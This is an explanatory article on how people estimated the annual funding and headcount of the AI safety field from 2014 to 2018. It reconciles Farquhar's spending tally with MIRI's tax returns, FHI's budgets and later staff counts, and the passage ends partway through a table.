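# Estimates of total AI safety funding and staffing, 2014 to 2018

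## What was being counted, and why did anyone count it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that very capable AI systems could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In 2014 nearly all the work to lower that risk took place at two small institutes, one in California and one in Oxford. Universities, companies and large donors joined in over the next four years, and a few people close to the field tried to add up its annual spending and count the people working in it. The results became known in shortened form as about ten million dollars a year and fewer than 100 people. Several authors then divided by these totals to estimate what one more dollar or researcher would achieve.

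The worry about advanced AI is much older than the field. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of Bostrom's simplified scenarios, an AI running a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it converts the Earth, and then ever larger parts of the universe, into paperclips. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which looked into the subject as a possible cause for donors, explained in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that the machine in such a scenario need not misunderstand what people want, because the flaw is in the goal its makers specified, which it pursues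 exactly.

### What counted as AI safety

One of the main tallies is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post that Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project wrote for AI Impacts, a website about trends in AI. Farquhar counted as AI safety funding the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He left out computer scientists who worked on related topics for other reasons.

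Farquhar counted work according to its purpose, so two people doing much the same research could be treated differently. Verification, for example, is the study of how to prove that a program has certain desired properties. Farquhar's total would include a verification researcher with a grant from a funder worried about advanced AI, but not a colleague who wanted more reliable aircraft software. Farquhar left out mainstream research of this kind because its relevance is hard to assess and its budgets are hard to obtain. The list consisted of projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out. If an organisation also did other work, Farquhar estimated the relevant share from its mix of projects.

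Most of the work counted was technical safety research or AI strategy. Technical safety research is work in mathematics and computer science on making AI systems do what their operators intend. AI strategy is research on how governments, companies and others should handle advanced AI. Farquhar also counted outreach, ethics research and training in rationality, but not policy work on near-term AI.

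Others defined the field more narrowly or more broadly. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP...*, a blog post calling for more money for the field, Andrew Critch computed a total of about $9 million a year from Farquhar's database, but warned that its definition of alignment research was "much more liberal" than Critch's own. GiveWell's overview included law, labour economics and the ethics of self-driving cars, because researchers had proposed all of these as part of making AI beneficial.

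### Who was in the field

Eight organisations recur in the tallies and in the arguments about them.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit for mathematical and computer science research on AI risk.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at the University of Oxford, opened in 2005 and studied threats to humanity's long-term future.
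- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit under the MIT professor Max Tegmark, started in 2014 and combined outreach with research grants.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.
- DeepMind, an AI company that dates from 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014, had a small safety group.
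- OpenAI, which went public with its plans in December 2015, was then a nonprofit AI research company.
- Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, and has gone by the name Coefficient Giving since November 2025.
- 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, published both of the shortened totals.

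Figures were scarce at first. In August 2015, GiveWell listed five institutes concerned with AI risk but could give a budget or revenue figure for only two of them. MIRI had about $1.2 million in revenue in 2014, and FHI had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. The other three were too new to have a figure.

### Why a total mattered

Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both had to compare causes that have little in common, such as malaria, prison reform and AI, and they used nearly the same three criteria. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* defines importance as how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply; neglectedness as how little attention it gets from others, especially other major philanthropists; and tractability as whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, applied these criteria to AI in *Potential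 Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and found extremely high importance, high neglectedness and reasonable tractability. Karnofsky considered the area neglected because few people in the risk-focused organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research, few mainstream researchers had any incentive to work on the risks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no large private funder in the area apart from Elon Musk. This argument did not include a spending figure.

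80,000 Hours wanted numbers. It had already called the field "mostly neglected" in 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), putting total funding at well under $10 million a year. The method behind such judgements appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which splits the good done by one extra person or dollar into three factors:

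good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra unit)

The middle terms cancel, so the product is the quantity wanted. The first factor is scale, the second is solvability (the counterpart of tractability) and the third is neglectedness. Calculating neglectedness requires knowing how much effort already exists. One more person is an increase of 2 percent if 50 people already work on a problem, but 0.02 percent if 5,000 do. The existing total of money or people is the denominator by which an estimated benefit is divided to get a value per dollar or per person, so using a total half the true size doubles the answer.

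80,000 Hours scored each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem with $1 million a year or 10 full-time staff scores 10 for neglectedness, one with $10 million or 100 staff scores 8, and one with $100 million or 1,000 staff scores 6. Robert Wiblin, who wrote the organisation's 2017 profile of AI risk, gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, with the note "$10m of annual funding". *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* summarises a ranking based on such scores, in which AI risk came first of ten causes and was rated more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which came last.

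The scoring also explains why rough totals seemed good enough. A total that is wrong by a factor of two moves the score by only 0.6 points, and 80,000 Hours treated any gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call. The difference between spending of $7 million and $12 million therefore hardly mattered for ranking causes, though it matters much more for estimating what a dollar achieves in absolute terms.

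The framework usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by groups consciously aiming at the problem, which suits a narrow definition like Farquhar's. Useful work by everyone else is accounted for under solvability. If outsiders are already making most of the progress, doubling the small group of insiders will solve less of what remains. The calculation is consistent only if it uses the same boundary throughout, so anyone who divides by the explicit community alone must also estimate what doubling that community alone would achieve.

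People also had reasons to count besides comparing causes. Farquhar wanted to see how the community was dividing its money and where it had blind spots. Critch argued that humanity was spending far too little, since the $9 million came to about 0.00001 percent of world output. Daniel Dewey (2017), a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-run course of civilisation, so a funder gets almost no feedback on whether its grants help. Open Philanthropy could at least track the field's growth, although Dewey granted that growth might turn out to be the wrong thing to pursue.

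### One more in ten, one more in a thousand

A toy example shows why a small field makes an extra person look valuable. Suppose researchers take the best projects first. The first project achieves 100 units of progress, the second 50, the third 33, and so on, so researcher number *k* adds 100 ÷ *k*. Someone who joins a field of 10 is the eleventh researcher and adds about 9 units, while someone who joins a field of 1,000 adds about 0.1. Even if the two are equally able and work equally hard, the one in the smaller field achieves about ninety times as much because better projects are still available.

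In this example, each doubling of the field adds roughly the same amount. Growing from 10 people to 20 adds 67 units, and growing from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 69. Returns therefore diminish logarithmically, and 80,000 Hours thought this was the most likely pattern for real problems too. Wiblin applied this to AI safety, telling readers that "the easiest and most useful discoveries are still available".

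In the same example, the average value of a researcher is much higher than the marginal value, which is the benefit of one more dollar or researcher. Ten researchers produce 293 units, an average of 29 each, but the eleventh adds only 9. The average therefore overstates marginal value more than threefold, and in a field of 1,000 it does so more than sevenfold. A donor or job-seeker needs the marginal figure. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* accordingly defines cause prioritisation as research into which causes offer the most benefit "for the marginal investment". *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the three criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when estimating it directly is too difficult or error-prone.

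The example assumes that the best projects come first and that each researcher can work alone, neither of which is obvious in a very young field. Dewey described a chicken-and-egg problem in academic AI safety, which needed professors able to take on students, students interested in the subject, and workshops where they could meet. Until those exist, the eleventh person may add more than the tenth. 80,000 Hours said returns might increase at very small scales but was unsure, because the first people to explore a problem also learn whether it is worth exploring.

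A more basic difficulty is that a field can be small for good reasons. 80,000 Hours accepted that neglect is a good sign only when others have ignored a problem for bad reasons. Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation about AI risk, because the technology might be more than a century away and work on it now "could easily be futile". If the first researcher contributes nothing instead of 100 units, the eleventh also contributes nothing, however few people work in the field.

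### Promises, spending and working time

Totals for the same year can differ because some count money when it is spent on the work, while others count it when a funder awards the grant, even if the recipient will use it over several years. Farquhar tried to count spending. FLI chose its first AI safety grants in 2015, but university administrations are slow to release money, so Farquhar assumed that for every $1 million awarded, recipients spent nothing in 2015, $370,000 in 2016, $310,000 in 2017 and the remaining $320,000 later. In a list of awards, the whole $1 million would fall in 2015, and funding would appear to jump a year before most of the new researchers had started.

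Some money also passed through several organisations. Musk and Open Philanthropy both gave to FLI, which passed some of the money on to a research centre on AI strategy connected with FHI. Adding together the donors' gifts, FLI's grants and FHI's budget would count that money three times. Farquhar therefore listed the centre only under FHI, but still suspected that some double counting remained.

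Part-time work causes a similar problem when counting people. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE but appear as two names on a list. "Fewer than 100 people" therefore describes a smaller effort if many of them had other duties. Hiring dates also matter. Farquhar put DeepMind's safety group at 3 to 4 FTEs at the end of 2016, but most of them had only just arrived. Someone who starts full time on 1 December counts as one FTE on 31 December, but as only a twelfth of an FTE in a count of the year's work.

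### Chronology, 2014 to 2018

Most of these dates follow the *Timeline of AI safety*.

- January 2014: Google announces that it has bought DeepMind.
- Spring 2014: FLI starts up.
- Summer 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- January 2015: FLI brings AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and many of them sign an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial.
- July 2015: FLI announces its first AI safety grants, out of a $10 million gift from Musk.
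- August 2015: Open Philanthropy publishes its first report on AI risk.
- December 2015: OpenAI announces itself to the public.
- April 2016: 80,000 Hours publishes its first profile of the problem.
- May 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority for the year.
- June 2016: researchers including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano release "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda for technical research.
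- August 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens with a grant from Open Philanthropy.
- February 2017: Farquhar publishes the tally of spending.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy awards OpenAI $30 million.
- October 2017: work begins on AI Watch, an online directory of people and organisations in AI safety.
- December 2017: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives about $5 million to the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new nonprofit that supports researchers.
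- May 2018: Open Philanthropy names its first seven AI Fellows.
- November 2018: MIRI announces that it will keep most of its new research private by default.

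## How much money was spent each year?

In February 2017 Farquhar estimated that spending on AI safety had been $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $9.09 million for 2017. His post for AI Impacts breaks each total down by type of work, here in millions of dollars:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research: universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
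| Technical research: industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research: non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| *All technical research* | *0.95* | *2.35* | *4.66* | *5.66* |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | to be determined |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |
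| Growth on the year before | | 87% | 100% | 39% |

Spending in 2016 was about 3.7 times the 2014 figure. Nearly all the growth in 2015 came from MIRI and the AI companies, which added $0.70 million each. Growth in 2016 was broader. Spending on university research rose from nothing to $1.22 million, while industry added $0.90 million, AI strategy $0.57 million and non-profit technical research only $0.19 million.

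Farquhar's commentary does not always match his table. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 percent in 2016, but in the table they grew by 61 percent, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. (Their 2015 growth, 16 percent, is closer to what he wrote.) He also thought that non-technical funding had not kept up with the rest of the field. It did lag over 2014 to 2016 as a whole, growing 2.4-fold while technical research spending grew almost fivefold, but in 2016 alone it grew slightly faster, by 104 percent against 98 percent.

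Farquhar also forecast that outreach spending would rise from $0.17 million to $1.10 million. This increase is more than a third of all the growth he expected in 2017. He did not explain it or say which projects would spend the money, and elsewhere in the post he remarked that there was little focused outreach.

### Which organisations Farquhar included

Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, up from little more than MIRI and FHI in 2014. The post names only about a dozen of them. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked for a list of the 50, but none of the replies gave one. That copy links to a data table, presumably the database Critch used to compute his own total.

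A few organisations account for most of the money, which limits how much the missing names matter. Farquhar put MIRI's 2016 budget at $1.75 million. Together with the $1.60 million for industry, that is just over half of the year's total. Many of the smaller organisations probably received FLI grants, since Farquhar credited those grants with the growth in small technical projects.

FHI matters most among the organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, because it also studied biotechnology and existential risk in general. Farquhar did not publish the share of FHI's budget that he counted, but the 2014 figures give a rough idea of it.

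### How the FLI schedule shaped the table

Farquhar applied the spending schedule described earlier (nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later) to every FLI grant. He took the percentages from aggregate data and warned that they would be wrong for individual grants.

Parts of the table appear to come directly from this schedule. Spending on ethics falls from $0.19 million in 2016 to $0.16 million in 2017, in proportion to the schedule's drop from 37 percent to 31 percent. The ethics spending therefore probably consists entirely of FLI grants, worth about $0.5 million in all.

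The schedule may also explain why the 2017 entries sum to $9.06 million, $0.03 million less than the printed total. The 2017 entry for rationality training is blank. If the $0.04 million for rationality training in 2016 was also FLI money, the schedule would give about $0.03 million for 2017, which is the missing amount.

University research must have had funding from sources other than FLI by 2017. If all of the $1.22 million spent in 2016 had come from FLI, the awards would have been worth $3.3 million, and recipients would have spent $1.02 million of that in 2017. Farquhar forecast $1.48 million for university research that year, so he must have expected at least $0.46 million from other sources. New university centres such as Russell's at Berkeley probably explain the difference.

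The growth rates depend heavily on the assumption that recipients spent nothing in 2015. If the university awards were worth $3.3 million and recipients spent 10 percent of the money in 2015 and 27 percent in 2016, the field's spending would be $3.61 million in 2015 and $6.23 million in 2016. It would have grown by 73 percent in 2016 instead of doubling, even though total spending over the two years would be the same.

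At least one recipient, MIRI, had FLI money in 2015. Its *2015 in review* (2016) records $166,943 in FLI grants that year and about $80,000 more for each of the next two years. MIRI may have been unusual because it did not have to wait for a university to release the funds. The timing of its grants should not affect the 2015 total, because Farquhar's non-profit figure for that year matches MIRI's overall expenses.

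### Was any money counted twice?

Farquhar suspected that some regranted money was still counted twice, and the 2016 non-profit figure suggests he was right. He described MIRI as the only non-profit doing technical research and gave its budget as $1.75 million, but the table lists $1.84 million for non-profits. The extra $90,000 appears to come from FLI, which granted MIRI $250,000 over three years. Thirty-seven percent of that grant is $92,500, and adding this to $1.75 million gives about $1.84 million.

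The same calculation works for 2017. The schedule puts 31 percent of the grant, or $77,500, in that year. If Farquhar expected MIRI to have a budget of $2.0 million, adding the $77,500 gives $2.08 million, the figure in the table. That budget is plausible because MIRI had projected spending $2 million to $2.2 million.

If Farquhar calculated the figures this way, he counted the grant twice, since MIRI's budget already included the work the grant paid for. The error would be about 1.4 percent of the 2016 total.

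### Industry spending in 2016

Companies did not publish what they spent on safety research, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time individuals spent on it. He multiplied that time by $300,000 per researcher per year, a figure meant to cover pay, overheads and computing. He called the result very rough.

Dividing each entry by $300,000 gives the working time behind it in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Industry spending works out to 2.3 FTEs in 2015 ($0.70 million), 5.3 in 2016 ($1.60 million), and 7 in the forecast for 2017 ($2.10 million).

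The figure of 5.3 agrees well with Farquhar's estimate of how many researchers the companies had at the end of 2016. He put DeepMind at 3 to 4 FTEs. He gave 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs for OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups, but didn't make clear whether he meant each group or both together. The total is 4 to 7 if he meant each, and 3.5 to 5.5 if he meant both together.

This agreement is a problem because most of DeepMind's safety researchers had only just arrived, while the table is meant to cover the whole year's work. If DeepMind had one safety researcher all year and added 2.5 FTEs on 1 November, and OpenAI and Google Brain had one FTE each all year, the companies would have provided 3.4 FTEs of work at a cost of about $1.0 million. The table would then overstate industry spending by almost $0.6 million, and the total for 2016 should be about $6.0 million.

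Farquhar may have known of other people in industry who worked on safety part of the time, which would make the overstatement smaller. But several researchers had also moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. If he counted a full year of their time at their new employers, he counted part of the year twice, because their old employers' budgets already included their pay until they left. He did warn that high salaries in industry made spending grow faster than the field itself.

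### Why there are two forecasts for 2017

The table gives $9.09 million for 2017, but a pie chart in the same post gives $10.5 million. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR had not published financial estimates for 2017, so Farquhar left it out of the table. For the chart, he assumed it would spend $1 million, which he thought was probably too low.

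Adding $1 million to $9.09 million gives $10.09 million, which still leaves $0.41 million unexplained. Farquhar said that he had left two items out of his forecasts entirely, a planned centre under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and FLI's next round of grants, so they cannot explain the difference. He revised the post in early February after receiving comments, so he may have updated the table without redrawing the chart.

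The $9.09 million figure is better for comparison with earlier years, because Farquhar did not include CFAR's budget in those years either. CFAR spent about $840,000 in 2014 and $920,000 in 2015. Including those amounts would raise the totals for those years to $2.59 million and $4.20 million. If CFAR spent the same in 2016 as in 2015, the 2016 total would be about $7.5 million.

With CFAR counted in both years, spending grew by about 40 percent from 2016 if the chart is right, and by 35 percent without the unexplained $0.41 million. Comparing $10.5 million with the $6.56 million for 2016 gives growth of 60 percent, but part of that comes from including CFAR in only one year.

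The total also probably should not include all of CFAR's budget. CFAR taught reasoning to people with varied interests, and its workshops brought in about $435,000 in 2014. Under Farquhar's rule for organisations with mixed purposes, only part of its spending should count as AI safety.

### Checking the figure for 2014

The 2014 total is the easiest to check because it covers only MIRI and FHI. GiveWell's August 2015 list of budgets gave $1,237,557 for MIRI in 2014 and about $1 million (converted from about £700,000) for FHI in 2013. These add up to about $2.2 million, well above Farquhar's $1.75 million.

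More than half of the gap arises because GiveWell used income for MIRI and Farquhar used spending. GiveWell's figure is the total donations reported in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). The $0.95 million in Farquhar's table is MIRI's expenses for the year, which were $947,787 according to the tax returns summarised by the news organisation ProPublica in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

GiveWell labelled the donations "revenue", but MIRI's total revenue in the tax return was $1,127,845, because it lost about $129,000 on sales of assets. The official figures for donations, total revenue and expenses that year therefore differ, and the highest is 31 percent above the lowest. Only the expenses count as spending.

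The other $0.80 million in Farquhar's 2014 total must be FHI's. FHI's budget of £700,000 was about $1.1 million at the 2013 exchange rate. If its 2014 budget was similar, Farquhar attributed a little under three quarters of it to AI safety. That share seems reasonable for the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but it is a judgement. Attributing half the budget would lower the 2014 total to about $1.5 million, and attributing all of it would raise the total to just over $2 million.

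Farquhar assigned the whole $1.75 million to MIRI and FHI and none to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American organisation that he described as a long-standing centre for AI strategy. The institute spent only about $117,000 in 2017, so leaving it out would not change the total much.

The division between technical research and strategy is less reliable than the total. Farquhar put all of MIRI's 2014 spending under technical research, although MIRI also published 54 interviews with experts, 15 strategic analyses and a popular book that year. In 2015 MIRI received $80,480 for AI Impacts, which worked on strategy and forecasting. FHI did some technical work, which Farquhar's table includes under strategy.

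A large part of the money also went on running the organisations. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces the 2014 tax return, shows that MIRI spent $418,511 on its programmes, $480,755 on management and general costs (including $107,971 in legal fees), and $48,521 on fundraising. Less than half of the $0.95 million that Farquhar listed as technical research in 2014 therefore went directly on programmes of any kind, though he was right to include overheads because they are a real cost of doing research.

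### MIRI's income and spending, 2014 to 2018

MIRI's tax returns also provide a check on Farquhar's non-profit figures for later years. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the donations and expenses come from ProPublica.

| Year | Donations to MIRI | MIRI's expenses | Farquhar's figure for non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
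| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 2.08 (forecast) |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 3.66 | |

Farquhar's figures for 2014 and 2015 match the returns to the nearest $10,000. His figure for 2016 is about $75,000 too high, which fits the suspicion that he counted the FLI grant twice. The 2017 forecast was only about $40,000 too low.

From 2014 to 2018, MIRI received $16.5 million in donations and spent $10.1 million, so counting its income instead of its spending would give a total about 60 percent higher. The gap was widest in 2017, when donations were more than two and a half times those of 2016 but spending rose by only 20 percent. MIRI attributed the 2017 donations partly to a boom in cryptocurrencies, which made up about 42 percent of that year's total. Spending was lower than MIRI had expected during the year, mainly because some researchers left.

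According to its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million, largely because extra donations the year before allowed it to expand faster. It ran more workshops to find potential researchers, hired nine research interns at a higher cost than planned, and spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and furnishing a new office.

The tax return gives a figure for 2018 that is a few percent lower, $3.66 million. MIRI expected such a difference because formal accounts spread the cost of a renovation over several years, while its own figures included the whole cost at once.

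MIRI's recorded expenses rose from $702,093 in 2013 to $947,787 in 2014, but some of the increase may come from a change in accounting method. In 2014 MIRI switched from cash accounting, which records money when it arrives or leaves, to accrual accounting, which records income when it is earned and costs when they are incurred.

### FHI's budget

FHI was part of the University of Oxford and filed no tax return of its own, so its spending is known only from occasional statements, such as the £700,000 budget for 2013. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its £1,620,452 grant to FHI in March of that year and put FHI's revenues and expenses at about £1 million a year each. It said most of the revenue came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict.

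The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) budget appears to have grown by about 43 percent in pounds between 2013 and early 2017. In dollars it grew much less, from about $1.1 million to $1.23 million, because the pound had fallen sharply. FHI paid most of its staff in pounds, so dollar figures understate how much it expanded. FHI reported that it grew by a third in 2016, with larger research and operations teams.

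An FHI budget of about £1 million is consistent with Farquhar's figure of $1.50 million for AI strategy in 2016. At the exchange rate of the March 2017 grant, that budget would make up about four fifths of the figure if all of FHI's work counted as AI strategy, and less if its biotechnology work were excluded. The rest would have gone to smaller groups such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

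The same grant also shows why a list of awards is a poor guide to spending. Such a list would include the full £1.62 million in 2017, but FHI intended to put £1 million of it into its reserves, which stood at about £327,000. The larger reserves would let FHI offer people jobs before it knew whether other grants would come through.

In October 2018, FHI received a much larger award of up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna (Oxford Martin School, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, 2018). £6 million was committed up front, and the rest was for recruiting staff. Only about two months of the year remained, so most of the money could not have affected FHI's spending in 2018.

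### Actual spending in 2017 and 2018

Nobody appears to have fully counted what the organisations in Farquhar's 2017 forecast actually spent, and only parts of the forecast can be checked. MIRI spent $2.12 million, and FHI was spending about $1.23 million a year. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had a budget of about £750,000, of which perhaps a little under half, or about $0.4 million, went on AI. Adding the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's $0.12 million brings the total for the four organisations to about $3.9 million.

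Farquhar had forecast $4.22 million for non-profit technical research and AI strategy combined, so this part of his forecast looks about right. The comparison is rough, because some of FHI's money went to work on other risks and the forecast may have covered a slightly different set of strategy groups.

The other $4.9 million or so was for companies, universities, outreach and ethics, and there are no accounts to check it against. The largest item was industry, for which Farquhar forecast $2.10 million. He noted that the companies had made no public commitment to expand their safety teams, so he multiplied a guess about future hiring by a guess about the cost of a researcher. He also thought new university centres might spend less than planned if they hired slowly.

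Farquhar made no forecast for 2018. He worried that funding would drop because the academic grants supporting FHI and the FLI recipients were due to end that year, although FLI had just announced a second round. MIRI's expenses, however, rose by 72 percent to $3.66 million, more than twice what Farquhar estimated for the entire field in 2014.

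## How many people worked on AI safety?

In 2017, about 30 people were doing technical research on AI safety, and perhaps 80 worked in the field in total, including strategy researchers and support staff. Both numbers are partly reconstructed because nobody took a full census at the time. The surviving counts come from an interview, a careers guide, a list on a discussion site and some later recollections, and they cover different groups of people.

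### Counts from 2014 to 2018

The earliest count is from Bostrom, whom Miles quoted in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* in 2014 as saying there were "maybe six people working full time" on the control problem, the technical question of how to keep a superintelligent machine under control. MIRI probably accounted for about half of them: its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and two full-time researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, announced the two hires in March 2014 and dated the start of its research team to that month.

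The six people Bostrom counted were a small part of the staff at their institutes. FHI alone grew from 5 to 16 people between 2011 and 2015, according to Wiblin, but that count included project managers, administrators and researchers on other risks.

Farquhar's post for AI Impacts lists 7 research fellows at MIRI and roughly 4 to 7 FTEs in industry at the end of 2016, for a total of roughly 11 to 14. It gives no headcount for universities. Research fellows at MIRI held permanent full-time positions, so the 7 exclude assistant research fellows, whose position MIRI compared to a postdoc's. MIRI was then planning a research team of 13 to 17.

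The best-known figure comes from Wiblin's 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, which gives an upper limit with no breakdown: "fewer than 100 people worldwide are directly working on the problem". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2022 that the field was still far from full and said it had about 100 technical researchers, up from about 30 in 2017.

Two figures are available for 2018. A hand count posted in September on LessWrong, a discussion site, found 37 safety-focused researchers besides those at MIRI, and another 38 people working on safety part time. The Berkeley branch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI reported 8 to 11 full-time equivalents that year.

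| Date | Counted by | Who was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom | Full-time workers on the control problem | about 6 |
| End of 2016 | Farquhar | Research fellows at MIRI and company researchers | 11 to 14 |
| 2017 | Wiblin | Everyone working directly on the problem | fewer than 100 |
| 2017 (stated in 2022) | Todd | Technical researchers | about 30 |
| September 2018 | LessWrong hand count | Safety-focused researchers outside MIRI | 37, plus 38 part time |
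| 2018 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley branch | 8 to 11 FTEs |

### Researchers, support staff and part-timers

Todd's 30 and Wiblin's "fewer than 100" can both be right, because Todd's figure leaves out strategy researchers and support staff. Farquhar expected spending on strategy in 2017 to be 38 percent of spending on technical research, which means about 11 strategy researchers at the same cost per person. Wiblin's profile says that around half the staff of a research organisation do other essential work, such as accounting, events and personnel management. Doubling the total of 41 researchers to allow for these staff gives 82 people.

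The true number may have been somewhat lower, because doubling probably allows for too many support staff. Universities and large companies have their own administrators, whom nobody would count as working on AI safety. If Wiblin meant only researchers, the real figure was less than half his limit.

Farquhar's spending forecast gives a separate check on Todd's estimate of 30. It implies 7 FTEs in industry for 2017, and MIRI had at least 7 researchers. The forecast also includes $1.48 million for technical research at universities. If a university researcher cost $100,000 a year, a plausible figure for a mix of students and postdocs, that money would have paid for about 15 people, bringing the total to 29. At $150,000 each, it would have paid for about 10, bringing the total to 24.

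The 2018 hand count looks higher, but part of the difference may come from who was included. MIRI probably had between 7 researchers, its number at the end of 2016, and 17, the top of its planned range. Adding them to the 37 gives 44 to 54 researchers. If the hand count included people working on strategy, it should be compared with the 2017 figure of 41 rather than 30, and the field had grown by 7 to 32 percent. If it covered only technical researchers, the field had grown by at least 47 percent.

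Including part-timers brings the 2018 list to between 82 and 92 people. But if each part-timer spent between a quarter and half of their time on safety, they contributed only 10 to 19 FTEs, for a total of roughly 54 to 73.

### Why AI Watch is not a headcount

Issa Rice's online directory, AI Watch, is meant to record when people started and left each position, but it may not give a better number because Rice set no firm criteria for inclusion. He generally looked for some original public output on AI safety, and a couple of blog posts could be enough. He also added office managers at safety organisations, and when he could not tell which members of an organisation worked on safety, he added everyone.

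In the version last updated in May 2023, Rice recorded 2,422 positions that had started by the end of 2016 and 709 that had ended by then. That leaves about 1,700 open positions, which is far too many to be a count of the field, as Wiblin thought fewer than 100 people worked on the problem at the time.

Several things inflate the number. In June 2018 the project expanded to cover organisations outside AI safety, and many of their staff appear in the same data. Rice recorded no end date for 5,819 of the 7,982 positions, so some people seem to still hold jobs they had left. One person can also hold many positions. Paul Christiano, for example, appears under nine organisations. The data also include board members and advisers, such as the actor Morgan Freeman, who is listed under FLI.

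The directory's labels are too incomplete to separate safety researchers from the rest, because 7,841 of the positions have no subject and only 50 are labelled as technical research. This makes a large difference for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Rice listed 82 people, including professors at other universities and former interns, while the center's Berkeley branch had 8 to 11 FTEs in 2018.

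Rice noted that the directory was missing individual researchers, former staff and interns, whom most organisations leave off their websites. It is useful for finding out who was connected with an organisation, but counting working time requires a judgement about each person.

### Why later reconstructions disagree

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how the field grew, with very different results for 2016. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) implies fewer than 50 technical researchers that year, while his update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, implies 108.

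Neither estimate uses staff numbers from 2016. Each time, McAleese listed the organisations he knew of, with their founding years and present staff, and filled in the earlier years with a simple rule. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line. As he later described it, an organisation began with one FTE, so that:

staff in a past year = 1 + (present staff − 1) × (years from founding to that year ÷ years from founding to the present)

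In 2025 he replaced this with a simpler method, which treated every organisation as if it had always had its current number of staff.

The change more than doubles the 2016 estimate for DeepMind. McAleese's 2025 list gives the company 30 technical safety researchers and a founding date of 2010. The newer rule therefore counts 30 in every year from 2010, when the company had only just started. The older rule, applied to the same entry, gives 1 + 29 × 6 ÷ 15, or about 13, for 2016. Farquhar estimated 3 to 4 at the time.

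Applying each rule to the list McAleese used with it gives these numbers of technical researchers for 2016:

| Organisation | 2022 list, straight-line growth | 2025 list, constant size | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 11 | 10 | 7 research fellows |
| FHI | 7 | 10 | |
| DeepMind | 9 | 30 | 3 to 4 FTEs |
| OpenAI | 1 | 15 | at most 1.5 FTEs |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 1 | 10 | opened in August 2016 |
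| David Krueger's group | 1 | 15 | Krueger was a PhD student |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 1 | 9 | Steinhardt was a PhD student |
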